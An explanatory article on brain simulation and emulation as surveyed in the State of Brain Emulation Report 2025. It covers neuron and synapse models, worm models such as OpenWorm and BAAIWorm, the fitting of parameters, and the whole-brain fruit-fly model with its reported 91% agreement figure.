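# Brain simulation and computational modeling in Maximilian Schons's State of Brain Emulation Report

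## What the report counts as an emulation, and how it compares neuron and synapse models

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings, so that the model behaves like the brain for the same reasons. Brains process information mainly with neurons, cells that send brief voltage pulses (spikes) to one another across junctions (synapses). To model a brain, researchers need to know which neurons connect to which, how each neuron responds to its input, and how the connections change with use. They get the wiring from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, which they trace through microscope images of preserved tissue. For the rest, they use recordings from living animals, or inference where they have no recordings.

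*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field across five organisms: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Maximilian Schons, a physician by training, led the project and coordinated its review. He shares first authorship with the computational biologist Niccolò Zanichelli, and their coauthors are Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. They wrote it to update the field's standard reference, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). On the project's page, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons writes that he and Freeman set out to write an article in November 2024 and found that they lacked the basis for half of their claims. The report appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in a revised version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, in January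 2026. The two versions differ in some definitions and figures.

Two of the report's authors have relevant interests. Shiu built the whole-brain fly model that the report reviews, and holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation. Schons owns MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the project and administered the authors' funds. The preprint discloses only Shiu's equity, while the January 2026 release discloses both interests. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when, by the authors' estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

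### Simulation and emulation

The report takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from Sandberg and Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as a brain, a simulation matches the brain's outputs but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation also matches the outputs, but by reproducing the chain of causes inside the brain, down to the level of biophysical detail the modeler chooses.

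Sandberg and Bostrom also offer a stricter formulation. Take a system with a state $x$, which changes by a rule $f$ under an input $I$, and an output $O$ that depends on the state through a function $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state $X$ and rule $F$, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of states. A model of a real brain probably can't meet this strict standard, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard: the model's errors must stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the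 model follows a path the original brain might have taken.

To show why the distinction matters, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But the diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

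Schons has not always used these terms as the report defines them. In May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, where Arkhipov works, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. His essay for general readers, *Building Brains on a Computer*, says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Only the Allen Institute remark fits the report's definition, which does not require a simulation to share the brain's architecture.

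### The minimal criteria and the meaning of "whole brain"

Since the definition leaves the level of detail open, almost any model could pass as an emulation at some coarse enough level. The authors therefore set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. As Zanichelli and colleagues summarize it in the January 2026 release, such a model must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons,
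- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without shape, and
- run at the timescale of spikes.

A model can meet the criteria without being accurate. For example, a network with every connection in the right place but the wrong strength at every synapse would still qualify. The State of Brain Emulation Report treats faithfulness as a separate, quantitative question of how well a model's predictions match measurements.

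The minimal criteria also leave out plasticity (lasting or temporary change in the connections) and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine, which alter how neurons respond), although the preprint grades models on both. A model that can never learn may therefore count as a minimal brain emulation. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's companion guide of October 2025, applies a much stricter standard, reserving the phrase "biologically faithful" for models that add the growth and pruning of connections, detailed neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body.

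The definition of "whole brain" also changed. In the preprint, it means a model with at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain. The January 2026 release raises this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The change is enough to affect borderline cases, including Shiu's fly model.

The virtual body in Schons's list is part of what the report calls embodiment, which means connecting a brain model to a simulated or robotic body that senses and acts. Software converts events in the environment into neural activity in the model, then converts the model's resulting activity into movement. Whether an emulation needs a body, and how closely that body must match the original, is disputed. People who lose sensory input or the ability to move can suffer functional deficits, which suggests that a brain needs continuous interaction to stay stable. A person's motor skills also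 fit the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones from the body shape mood and drive. On the other hand, people lose limbs and organs, or hear through cochlear implants, and remain who they are. On this view, a working generic body would be enough if the emulated brain can adapt to it. The disagreement is mostly about preserving a particular person. It matters less for a worm or a fly, where the practical use of a body is to let researchers compare the model's behavior with the animal's.

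### Neuron models, from the simplest to the most detailed

A neuron model is a set of equations that turns input into a voltage or a series of spikes. The cheapest one in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, which goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907. Its equation, as it appears in *An Introductory Review of Spiking Neural Network and Artificial Neural Network* (2022), is

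$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the membrane potential, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, and $u_{rest}$ is its value when the cell is at rest. $I(t)$ is the incoming current at time $t$, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage responds. The leak term, $-(u - u_{rest})$, pulls the voltage back toward rest. A separate rule registers a spike and resets the voltage when $u$ reaches a fixed threshold. Under a steady current $I_0$, the voltage rises toward $u_{rest} + R I_0$. The neuron fires at regular intervals if that value is above the threshold and otherwise does not fire.

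The LIF neuron captures how inputs add up and trigger an all-or-nothing spike. It omits the cell's shape and its ion channels (the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane). It also assumes that inputs add linearly, and its voltage moves far too slowly near the threshold, according to Neuromatch's course material. One update takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison, according to *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004). That is four operations per simulated millisecond with one update per millisecond, or 40 with ten. The preprint gives the same range of 4 to 40.

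Izhikevich had little patience with it. He listed 20 firing behaviors of real neurons, and the LIF neuron manages three: steady firing, a firing rate that rises smoothly with the input, and the summing of inputs. It cannot fire in bursts, shift its threshold or fire on release from inhibition. He called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". He was also recommending a model of his own, which has two variables:

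$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I(t), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a(bv - u)$$

Here $v$ is the membrane potential, and $u$ now stands for a recovery variable that pushes the voltage back down after activity. The parameter $a$ sets how fast recovery proceeds, and $b$ sets how strongly it depends on the voltage. Two more parameters set the values of $v$ and $u$ after a spike. A modeler can reproduce the firing patterns of all known types of cortical neurons by choosing these four numbers. But the equations do not represent individual ion channels, so the numbers do not correspond to anything an experimenter could measure directly in the membrane. Izhikevich estimated that the model needs 13 operations per millisecond. The figure in the preprint is 10 to 40 for coarse runs, and hundreds or thousands when accuracy requires small time steps.

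The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron starts from the channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, and in its textbook form the voltage $V$ follows

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V - E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V - E_K) - g_L(V - E_L)$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each $g$ is a maximal conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The gating variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels have opened. Each follows its own equation. The threshold and the shape of the spike emerge from the currents, whereas the LIF model imposes them by rule. A modeler can add more channel types as the data allow. A single Hodgkin-Huxley unit does not represent the cell's geometry. Izhikevich counted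 1,200 operations per millisecond for this model, and the preprint gives a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

These numbers suggest that Hodgkin-Huxley needs about a hundred times as much computation as Izhikevich's model, but later work gives reason to doubt this. Izhikevich had used time steps of 1 ms for his own model and 0.1 ms for Hodgkin-Huxley. In 2014 Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, instead worked out which time step each model needs for an accurate solution. The LIF neuron still needed the least computation, but the other two needed about the same amount. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, reversed the old ranking: Hodgkin-Huxley was accurate and needed little computation, Izhikevich's model needed the most, and the LIF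 neuron was among the least accurate. They also concluded that a count of operations is a poor guide to the computing resources a simulation actually uses. Both teams tested only regular spiking, so their results don't show how much computation the models need for bursts and the other patterns for which Izhikevich designed his model. Still, the report's per-neuron figures are also operation counts, and they are best read as orders of magnitude.

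Multi-compartment models represent the neuron's shape by dividing it into electrically coupled segments, each with its own channels, and computing the current that flows between neighbors. They can represent local spikes in the dendrites (the branches that receive input) and spikes that travel backward from the cell body into the dendrites. Detailed versions have thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. Computation, memory, and the number of values that modelers have to measure or guess all grow roughly in proportion to the number of compartments.

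Molecular dynamics, the most detailed approach, follows individual atoms. It can show how a single ion channel opens and lets particles through, which every coarser model takes as given. Simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on powerful hardware, but channels often operate over milliseconds or longer. The State of Brain Emulation Report considers it unrealistic at present to model even one neuron this way for a useful length of time, and expects molecular dynamics to contribute indirectly by supplying values for coarser models.

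### Synapse models

In the simplest synapse model, each connection has a fixed weight, and every arriving spike instantly changes the current in the receiving neuron by that amount. This takes very little computation. Real responses rise and fade, and modelers often describe this with an alpha function, proportional to $t\,e^{-t/\tau_s}$, which peaks at a time $\tau_s$ after the spike. A modeler can apply the curve directly to the current or, with more computation, to the conductance, so that the effect of a spike also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. In both cases, every spike in a rapid train adds the same curve, regardless of how many came before it.

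The Tsodyks-Markram model removes that limitation. It gives the synapse a pool of resources. Each spike uses up a share of what is left, and the pool then refills. If a spike uses half the pool and the next arrives before any recovery, the second response is half the size of the first. Versions of the model can also represent facilitation, in which repeated spikes temporarily strengthen the response. The model fits experimental data well, but the computer has to track extra variables at each synapse. The changes in synaptic strength also fade within seconds, so they cannot store a memory.

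Modelers represent lasting changes in synapse strength with rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. The basic rule compares pairs of spikes and doesn't capture effects that depend on firing frequency or bursts. Extended versions track several spikes or the inflow of calcium, but need more computation and data. The data are hard to collect because the changes unfold over hours or days.

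Researchers have studied the computational demands of synapse models much less than those of neuron models, although synapses often account for most of the computation. The State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that simulating one mouse neuron and its synapses in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. The low end is for LIF neurons with alpha-function synapses, and the high end is for five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses. A LIF neuron alone needs at most 40,000 operations per second, so synapses account for nearly all of the computation at the low end. Neither estimate includes long-term plasticity, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories.

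### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation depends on scale separation, meaning that behavior at one level is insensitive to the details below it. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits and logic, without modeling the currents in its chips, because the logic is insensitive to the small-scale physics. A turbulent fluid has no scale separation, since small disturbances change its large-scale flow. If brains have scale separation at some level between atoms and whole regions, a model at that level is enough; otherwise, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants favored levels ranging from spiking networks, through compartments with ion channels, to models that also track metabolite and neurotransmitter concentrations. The poll is weak evidence, and that range covers nearly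 everything between a LIF neuron and a biochemical model that needs far more computation.

Zanichelli and colleagues hold that only experiments can narrow down which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They leave open whether those include glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators, gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons) or specific proteins. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, weigh better performance against the resources needed to collect data and run the model, and would use functional tests to guide the choice. The official summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, says researchers must learn which structures are essential before they scale up to mammals. It proposes looking for the answer in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, where it may be possible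 to measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual.

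## Worm models: OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and the difficulty of fitting parameters

Critics of brain emulation often point out that there is still no convincing digital roundworm, even though the animal has only about 300 neurons and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986. They argue that if researchers can't simulate a worm, there is little reason to expect them to simulate a mouse. Schons puts the objection similarly in his guide. People in the field were also too optimistic. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who ran a worm project called Nemaload, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025).

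Schons and his coauthors answer that modelers need to know not only the wiring but also how strongly each connection acts, whether it excites or inhibits, and how each neuron responds to its input. To find out, researchers have to record neural activity and perturb it by switching chosen neurons on or off to see the effects. Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, only reached the worm in 2005. Recording is still hard. Schons writes in his essay that a crawling worm's head is 50 micrometers wide and swings by nearly twice that distance every second. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilized worm and less than a third when it moves freely. An ordinary computer can run a model of this size, so computing power is not the obstacle.

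This is a good explanation of why earlier attempts fell short, but it doesn't show that a worm model would succeed with enough data. Nobody has collected enough to find out.

### OpenWorm

OpenWorm began in 2011 as an attempt to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its crawling body. By 2018, more than 90 volunteers in 16 countries had contributed, without central funding. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the project as a stack of programs, each passing its output to the next.

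The lowest layer is a set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the worm's ion channels. A program called c302 combines these with the connectome to build a network of neurons and muscles. It computes the voltage and resulting calcium level in each muscle cell, then passes the calcium level to a second program, Sibernetic, which represents the body and the surrounding fluid or gel as a mass of particles. Sibernetic converts calcium into muscle force, calculates how the body bends, and produces a moving outline that the team can compare with videos of real worms. Nobody knew how much neural detail the behavior required, so Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) made the level adjustable in *c302*. Users can run the same network with simple integrate-and-fire neurons or detailed multi-compartment ones.

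The first large gap in the data was in the measurements needed for the channel equations. Researchers measure channels by patch clamp, sealing a fine glass electrode against a cell's membrane and recording the current, but they had done this for only a small minority of the worm's channels. For the others, the OpenWorm team used measurements of related channels in other species. This is a reasonable starting point because most of the worm's channels have close relatives in vertebrates, but a related channel may open at a different voltage or speed.

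Signals also ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the virtual worm could not sense its own posture or react to touch. In the 2018 version, the modelers set the neurons' voltage patterns by hand. The worm's crawling therefore showed that the muscle and body models could turn a suitable pattern into movement, but it was weak evidence that the worm's wiring would produce that pattern.

OpenWorm's approach to testing was more advanced. In addition to the usual automatic tests that check whether code runs correctly, the team used a library called SciUnit to write tests that compare a model's output with experimental measurements. For example, a test can check whether a simulated channel passes the same current as a real one. Developers get a warning when a code change breaks the match.

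The model reproduced basic crawling but did not find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. Sarma and colleagues themselves called its level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Their next goal was the tap response, in which a worm backs away when tapped, and this required sensory feedback. According to Asterisk, a lack of data has kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress toward a scientific whole-brain simulation in the past ten years. One OpenWorm design document, *DD002*, calls for a single simulation of all 302 neurons in which crawling speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude fall within 15% of those of real worms.

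### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm connects a simulated worm brain and body in a closed loop. Zhao and colleagues, a team led by Lei Ma at Peking University, published it in December 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and body representation. Zanichelli and colleagues list Ma as a contributor.

The team first built detailed models of five neurons, each representing a functional group: the sensory neuron AWC, the interneurons AIY and RIM, the command neuron AVA and the motor neuron VD5. The models use 14 types of ion channel and divide each cell into compartments less than 2 micrometers long. The team adjusted them until their current-voltage curves matched patch-clamp recordings, then gave every other neuron the parameters of its group's representative, as OpenWorm's *DD027* explains. This made the model feasible, but the team checked only five neurons directly against recordings,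 and the model left out differences between neurons in the same group.

The preprint and OpenWorm's document both describe the resulting network as having 136 multi-compartment neurons. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a summary from the team's own institution, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, instead describes the entire 302-neuron system. The preprint lists expansion to the full nervous system as a remaining task, so 136 is probably right. That is 45% of the worm's neurons, below the 95% that the January 2026 release requires for a whole brain.

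Next, the team connected the neurons with synapses and gap junctions. They set the strength of each connection with an optimization program, which adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons rose and fell together as neurons do in calcium imaging, which records activity through a fluorescent signal slower than individual spikes. The target was a correlation matrix, a table with one number for every pair of neurons, from 1 (always rising and falling together) to −1 (always moving in opposite directions). The final mean squared error was 0.076. The program did not strictly follow what is known about each neuron's neurotransmitter.

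Finally, they connected the network to a body with 96 muscles and a frame of 3,341 tetrahedra, and placed the body in a simulated fluid. A food gradient stimulates the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. The virtual worm zigzags toward the food. The body simulation runs in real time at 30 frames per second.

The square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so a typical entry in the model's correlation matrix is off by roughly that much on a scale from −1 to 1. The model reproduces the general pattern, with sizable errors for individual pairs of neurons. The team also chose the connection strengths to produce this match, so the match can't independently test them. Even a perfect match wouldn't show which neurons drive which. If neurons A and B are strongly correlated, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. All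 three circuits can produce the same correlation, but silencing A would change B's activity only in the first.

The team did run such experiments inside the model. Removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions changed the network's overall activity and impaired forward movement. This shows which parts the model depends on, but learning whether the real worm depends on them in the same way would require matching experiments in animals.

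Other groups have built closed-loop worms. *modWorm*, the software described in the University of Washington thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the complete connectome with a body that feeds its posture back to the nervous system. The model crawls forward or backward in response to neural stimulation or an external push. The project website describes such closed-loop simulations as reproducing "basic behaviors", but in his guide Schons compares today's models to a disappointing zoo in which "even the worm can't really crawl".

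### Ways of setting the parameters

Both worm projects had to choose values that nobody had measured. In this process, called parameter fitting, modelers adjust the unknown values until the model's behavior matches the measurements they have.

The oldest method is to fit the parameters by hand. A modeler changes a few values, such as the firing threshold or the density of a channel, runs the model, and repeats until the voltage trace looks right. This works for a simple neuron and a single recording, but the fitted model often fails on new inputs, and the modeler rarely learns whether other values would have worked as well.

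Genetic algorithms automate the search by creating many candidate models with different parameter values, scoring each against the recordings, keeping the best, and mixing and mutating their values to make the next generation. In 2007 Druckmann and colleagues scored candidates on several features at once, such as firing rate and spike shape, and measured each error against the natural variation between recordings. The method needs only the model's output, not its equations, but it requires a great many simulation runs, and the search becomes harder with every added parameter. Schons says a single model neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters.

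Gradient descent scales better. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters together to reduce it. Testing 50,000 parameters one at a time would take at least 50,000 runs, whereas a differentiable simulator can compute the whole gradient by working backward through one run. Deistler and colleagues built such a simulator, Jaxley, for detailed neuron models. Hodgkin-Huxley equations suit the method because they are smooth. An integrate-and-fire neuron resets suddenly, and the gradient can't be calculated at the reset, so modelers have to approximate the reset or use another method, such as training a network to infer parameters directly from recordings.

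A fourth option is to drop the biological equations and train a general-purpose neural network on recordings alone. The modeler doesn't have to guess channel properties, but the network needs far more data, and its internal connections may not correspond to anything in the animal. Under the definitions in the State of Brain Emulation Report, such a network would be a simulation.

### When different parameters give the same output

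When several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well, a better search method cannot identify the correct one. This problem, called parameter degeneracy, appears even in a single neuron with one input. Suppose the neuron's voltage rises by 5 millivolts whenever the input is active. The rise equals the neuron's resistance times the current from the synapse, so it could come from 1 gigaohm and 5 picoamperes or from 2 gigaohms and 2.5 picoamperes. More recordings of that steady response cannot distinguish between the two.

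A perturbation can distinguish the two neurons. Injecting a known current of 2 picoamperes raises the first neuron's voltage by 2 millivolts and the second's by 4. The two might also differ in how quickly they respond, but calcium imaging is usually too slow to show it.

The same example shows a danger in pooling data from different animals. If two worms have these two sets of values, the average worm has a resistance of 1.5 gigaohms and a synaptic current of 3.75 picoamperes, giving a response of 5.6 millivolts, which neither worm shows. Real neurons do vary in this way. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2026) describes a method that generates many neuron models with the same target activity. Their maximal conductances often differ several-fold, consistent with the variation experimenters have measured in identified neurons.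 Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording complain in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) that existing worm datasets are too small for whole-worm models and come from different worms. Worm wiring varies little between individuals, which makes pooling safer than it would be in a mouse, but similar wiring doesn't guarantee similar conductances.

Knowing the connectome may not remove this uncertainty. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of the solutions that remain when a modeler knows the wiring but not the physiology of individual neurons. Beiran described the approach in a 2024 talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. One artificial network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. A second, the student, has the same connections but different biophysical parameters,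 and is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connectome was often not enough to make the student's dynamics match the teacher's.

More encouragingly, recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the degeneracy, according to the talk's abstract on World Wide (2024), a site for scientific seminars. The theory can also help experimenters choose which neurons to record. If this carries over to animals, a worm model may not need recordings of all 302 neurons. But the teacher in these tests is an artificial network. A real worm has forms of signaling that a modeler may have left out, and a student network without them may fit the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the rest.

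### How many worms would be enough

The preprint contains one attempt to estimate how much data a worm model needs. It starts from *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, in which Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings alone. They pooled eight public datasets covering 284 worms, some crawling, some immobilized and some asleep. The average number of identified neurons per worm ranged from 34 to 110 across the datasets. Of the worm's 302 neurons, 247 appeared at least once, some in only one animal.

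The networks had to predict each neuron's activity one time step ahead, or about two-thirds of a second. The researchers compared them with a baseline that assumes the next value will equal the current one. Only the recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, beat this baseline. The researchers trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half, so the results don't show how well the networks would predict activity in a worm that was not in the training data.

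More data helped. For the architecture that improved fastest, the error $E$ fell with the amount of data $D$ roughly as

$$E \propto D^{-0.65}$$

Doubling the data therefore divides the error by $2^{0.65}$, or about 1.57. The preprint, to which Simeon contributed, extends this to longer predictions. Taking 20 steps (about 13 seconds) as the current limit, it estimates that reaching 180 steps (two minutes) would require about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

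The figure follows if the prediction horizon grows in inverse proportion to the error. Going from 20 to 180 steps is a ninefold increase, so the error must fall ninefold, and the data must grow by

$$9^{1/0.65} \approx 29.4$$

Multiplying 284 worms by 29.4 gives about 8,350. The assumption is reasonable if each step adds an independent error of similar size, because the total squared error then grows in proportion to the number of steps. It fails if existing errors grow with each step, as in a chaotic system. If the squared error doubled every 10 steps, predicting another 160 steps would require an initial squared error about 65,000 times smaller and about 26 million times as much data. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the range Simeon and colleagues tested. They made no such forecast, and wrote that their results fall short of long-horizon prediction.

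The preprint is also inconsistent on this point. Its methods chapter cites the same study for the claim that highly predictive worm models need "almost an order of magnitude" more recordings. Tenfold more data would cut the error by a factor of about 4.5 and, on the same assumption, extend the horizon to about 90 steps, or one minute. The two passages may use different standards of success, but neither number should carry much weight in planning an experiment. The largest of the eight datasets has 103 worms, so 8,400 worms would mean about 80 more datasets of that size.

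Some modelers avoid the data shortage by building less ambitious models. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model designed for experiments that each record only some of the worm's neurons. The model treats neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behavior is known, so it doesn't have to learn how every neuron affects every other. It can predict a worm's movement from neural recordings outside its training data, and neural activity from the worm's shape. It isn't built to predict the effects of changes such as cutting a particular synapse, which an emulation should be able to do.

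### Signals outside the wiring

The most direct evidence on what the worm's connections do comes from perturbing neurons and observing the effects. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording responses across the worm's head. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all the directed pairs that 302 neurons can form. For these pairs, they measured values that modelers had been missing: whether the signal excited or inhibited the receiving neuron, its strength, its direction and how it changed over time.

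The measured signals differed from predictions based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signaling, in which neurons influence one another through chemicals that act outside the synapses. Electron microscope images of the wiring don't show these routes. This weakens the simple answer to the critics, that the worm's wiring was complete and only its parameters were missing. It also creates a problem for models like BAAIWorm. If a model contains only synapses and gap junctions, an optimization program may match the worm's activity by giving them the wrong strengths to make up for the missing extrasynaptic signals.

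Randi's atlas also gives modelers a harder test than a correlation matrix. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) applies this test to a simulated network of neurons involved in forward and backward crawling. The study stimulated each simulated neuron in turn, measured how far the others' activity moved from its resting level, and compared the resulting map with the one from real worms. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons for forward movement settled at higher activity than those for reversal, so the network favored crawling forward.

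In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed extending this approach to the whole nervous system by systematically perturbing neurons until they know how each one turns its inputs into outputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments and have not published a budget.

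## The whole-brain fly model, and how brain models are tested

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's nervous system, but the best-known model of it has only one fitted parameter. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, using the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. They gave all neurons the same properties, rather than fitting each neuron's separately, to see how much the wiring alone could predict.

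### How the model works

Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a voltage $v_i$ and a synaptic input $g_i$, both in millivolts:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T_{mbr}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

When neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$w_{ji} = W_{syn} \times s_j \times n_{ji}$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 ms. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant $T_{mbr}$ of 20 ms. When the voltage rises from its resting value of −52 mV to −45 mV, the neuron spikes, and the voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. These constants come from earlier fly studies.

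The sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, comes from a program that predicts which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues made a neuron inhibitory if the program assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of its output sites, and excitatory otherwise. Treating glutamate as inhibitory is risky because it can excite or inhibit in flies, and about 24% of the neurons use it. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

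The remaining parameter is $W_{syn}$, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same everywhere in the model. The team set it using the feeding reflex, in which a fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. Motor neuron 9 (MN9) lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. They chose $W_{syn}$ so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate, which gave 0.275 mV. With this value, one spike through one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 mV, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

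To run an experiment, the team feeds random spikes into chosen sensory neurons and watches which other neurons respond. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### What the 91% figure counts

Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis when researchers activate them. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. The model did less well at predicting which cells the reflex requires. Real flies need five of the ten types for the reflex, but only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

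Shiu and colleagues also tested whether the specific wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection weights. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

The most convincing result was unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. But in the model these neurons suppressed MN9, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons did. When the team activated the Ir94e neurons with light in real flies, proboscis extension to weak sugar water decreased. This didn't stop extension to strong sugar water, whereas activating the bitter-sensing neurons did.

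A second circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae, is a more independent test because the team had not used it for calibration. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. From these counts, one would expect both groups to activate it. In the model only the first did, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's input in the model, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in animals.

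Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. The predictions were qualitative, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Most came from one screen, in which the researchers activated 106 cell types and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those did cause it. Four of the other 95 also caused movement, so 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were correct. But only 14 types caused movement, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. Agreement on the predictions outside the screen was 84%.

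This is still a strong result for a model with one fitted number, and changing that number by 30% in either direction only lowered the overall figure to 85% or 88%. But the figure measures the share of correct answers to questions about feeding and grooming, not how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces. The questions didn't cover flight, courtship or learning. Shiu and colleagues also don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

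Some of the errors follow from what the model leaves out. No neuron in the model fires spontaneously, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom causes proboscis extension, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because that other neuron is already silent. The model also has no gap junctions, and it treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory cells. It failed on a cell type called Usnea. Further experiments suggest that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model's connections never change, so it can't learn.

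Whether the model is a minimal brain emulation depends partly on how many neurons a fly has. Zanichelli and colleagues give a count of about 140,000, and the model's 127,400 neurons are 91% of that. This is above the preprint's 90% threshold for a whole brain but below the 95% threshold in the January 2026 release. If the total were 130,000, the share would be 98% and the model would meet both thresholds. The requirement to represent the diversity of cell types is a bigger obstacle, because the model's neurons differ in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit, but all respond to input in the same way.

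### A visual system trained to detect motion

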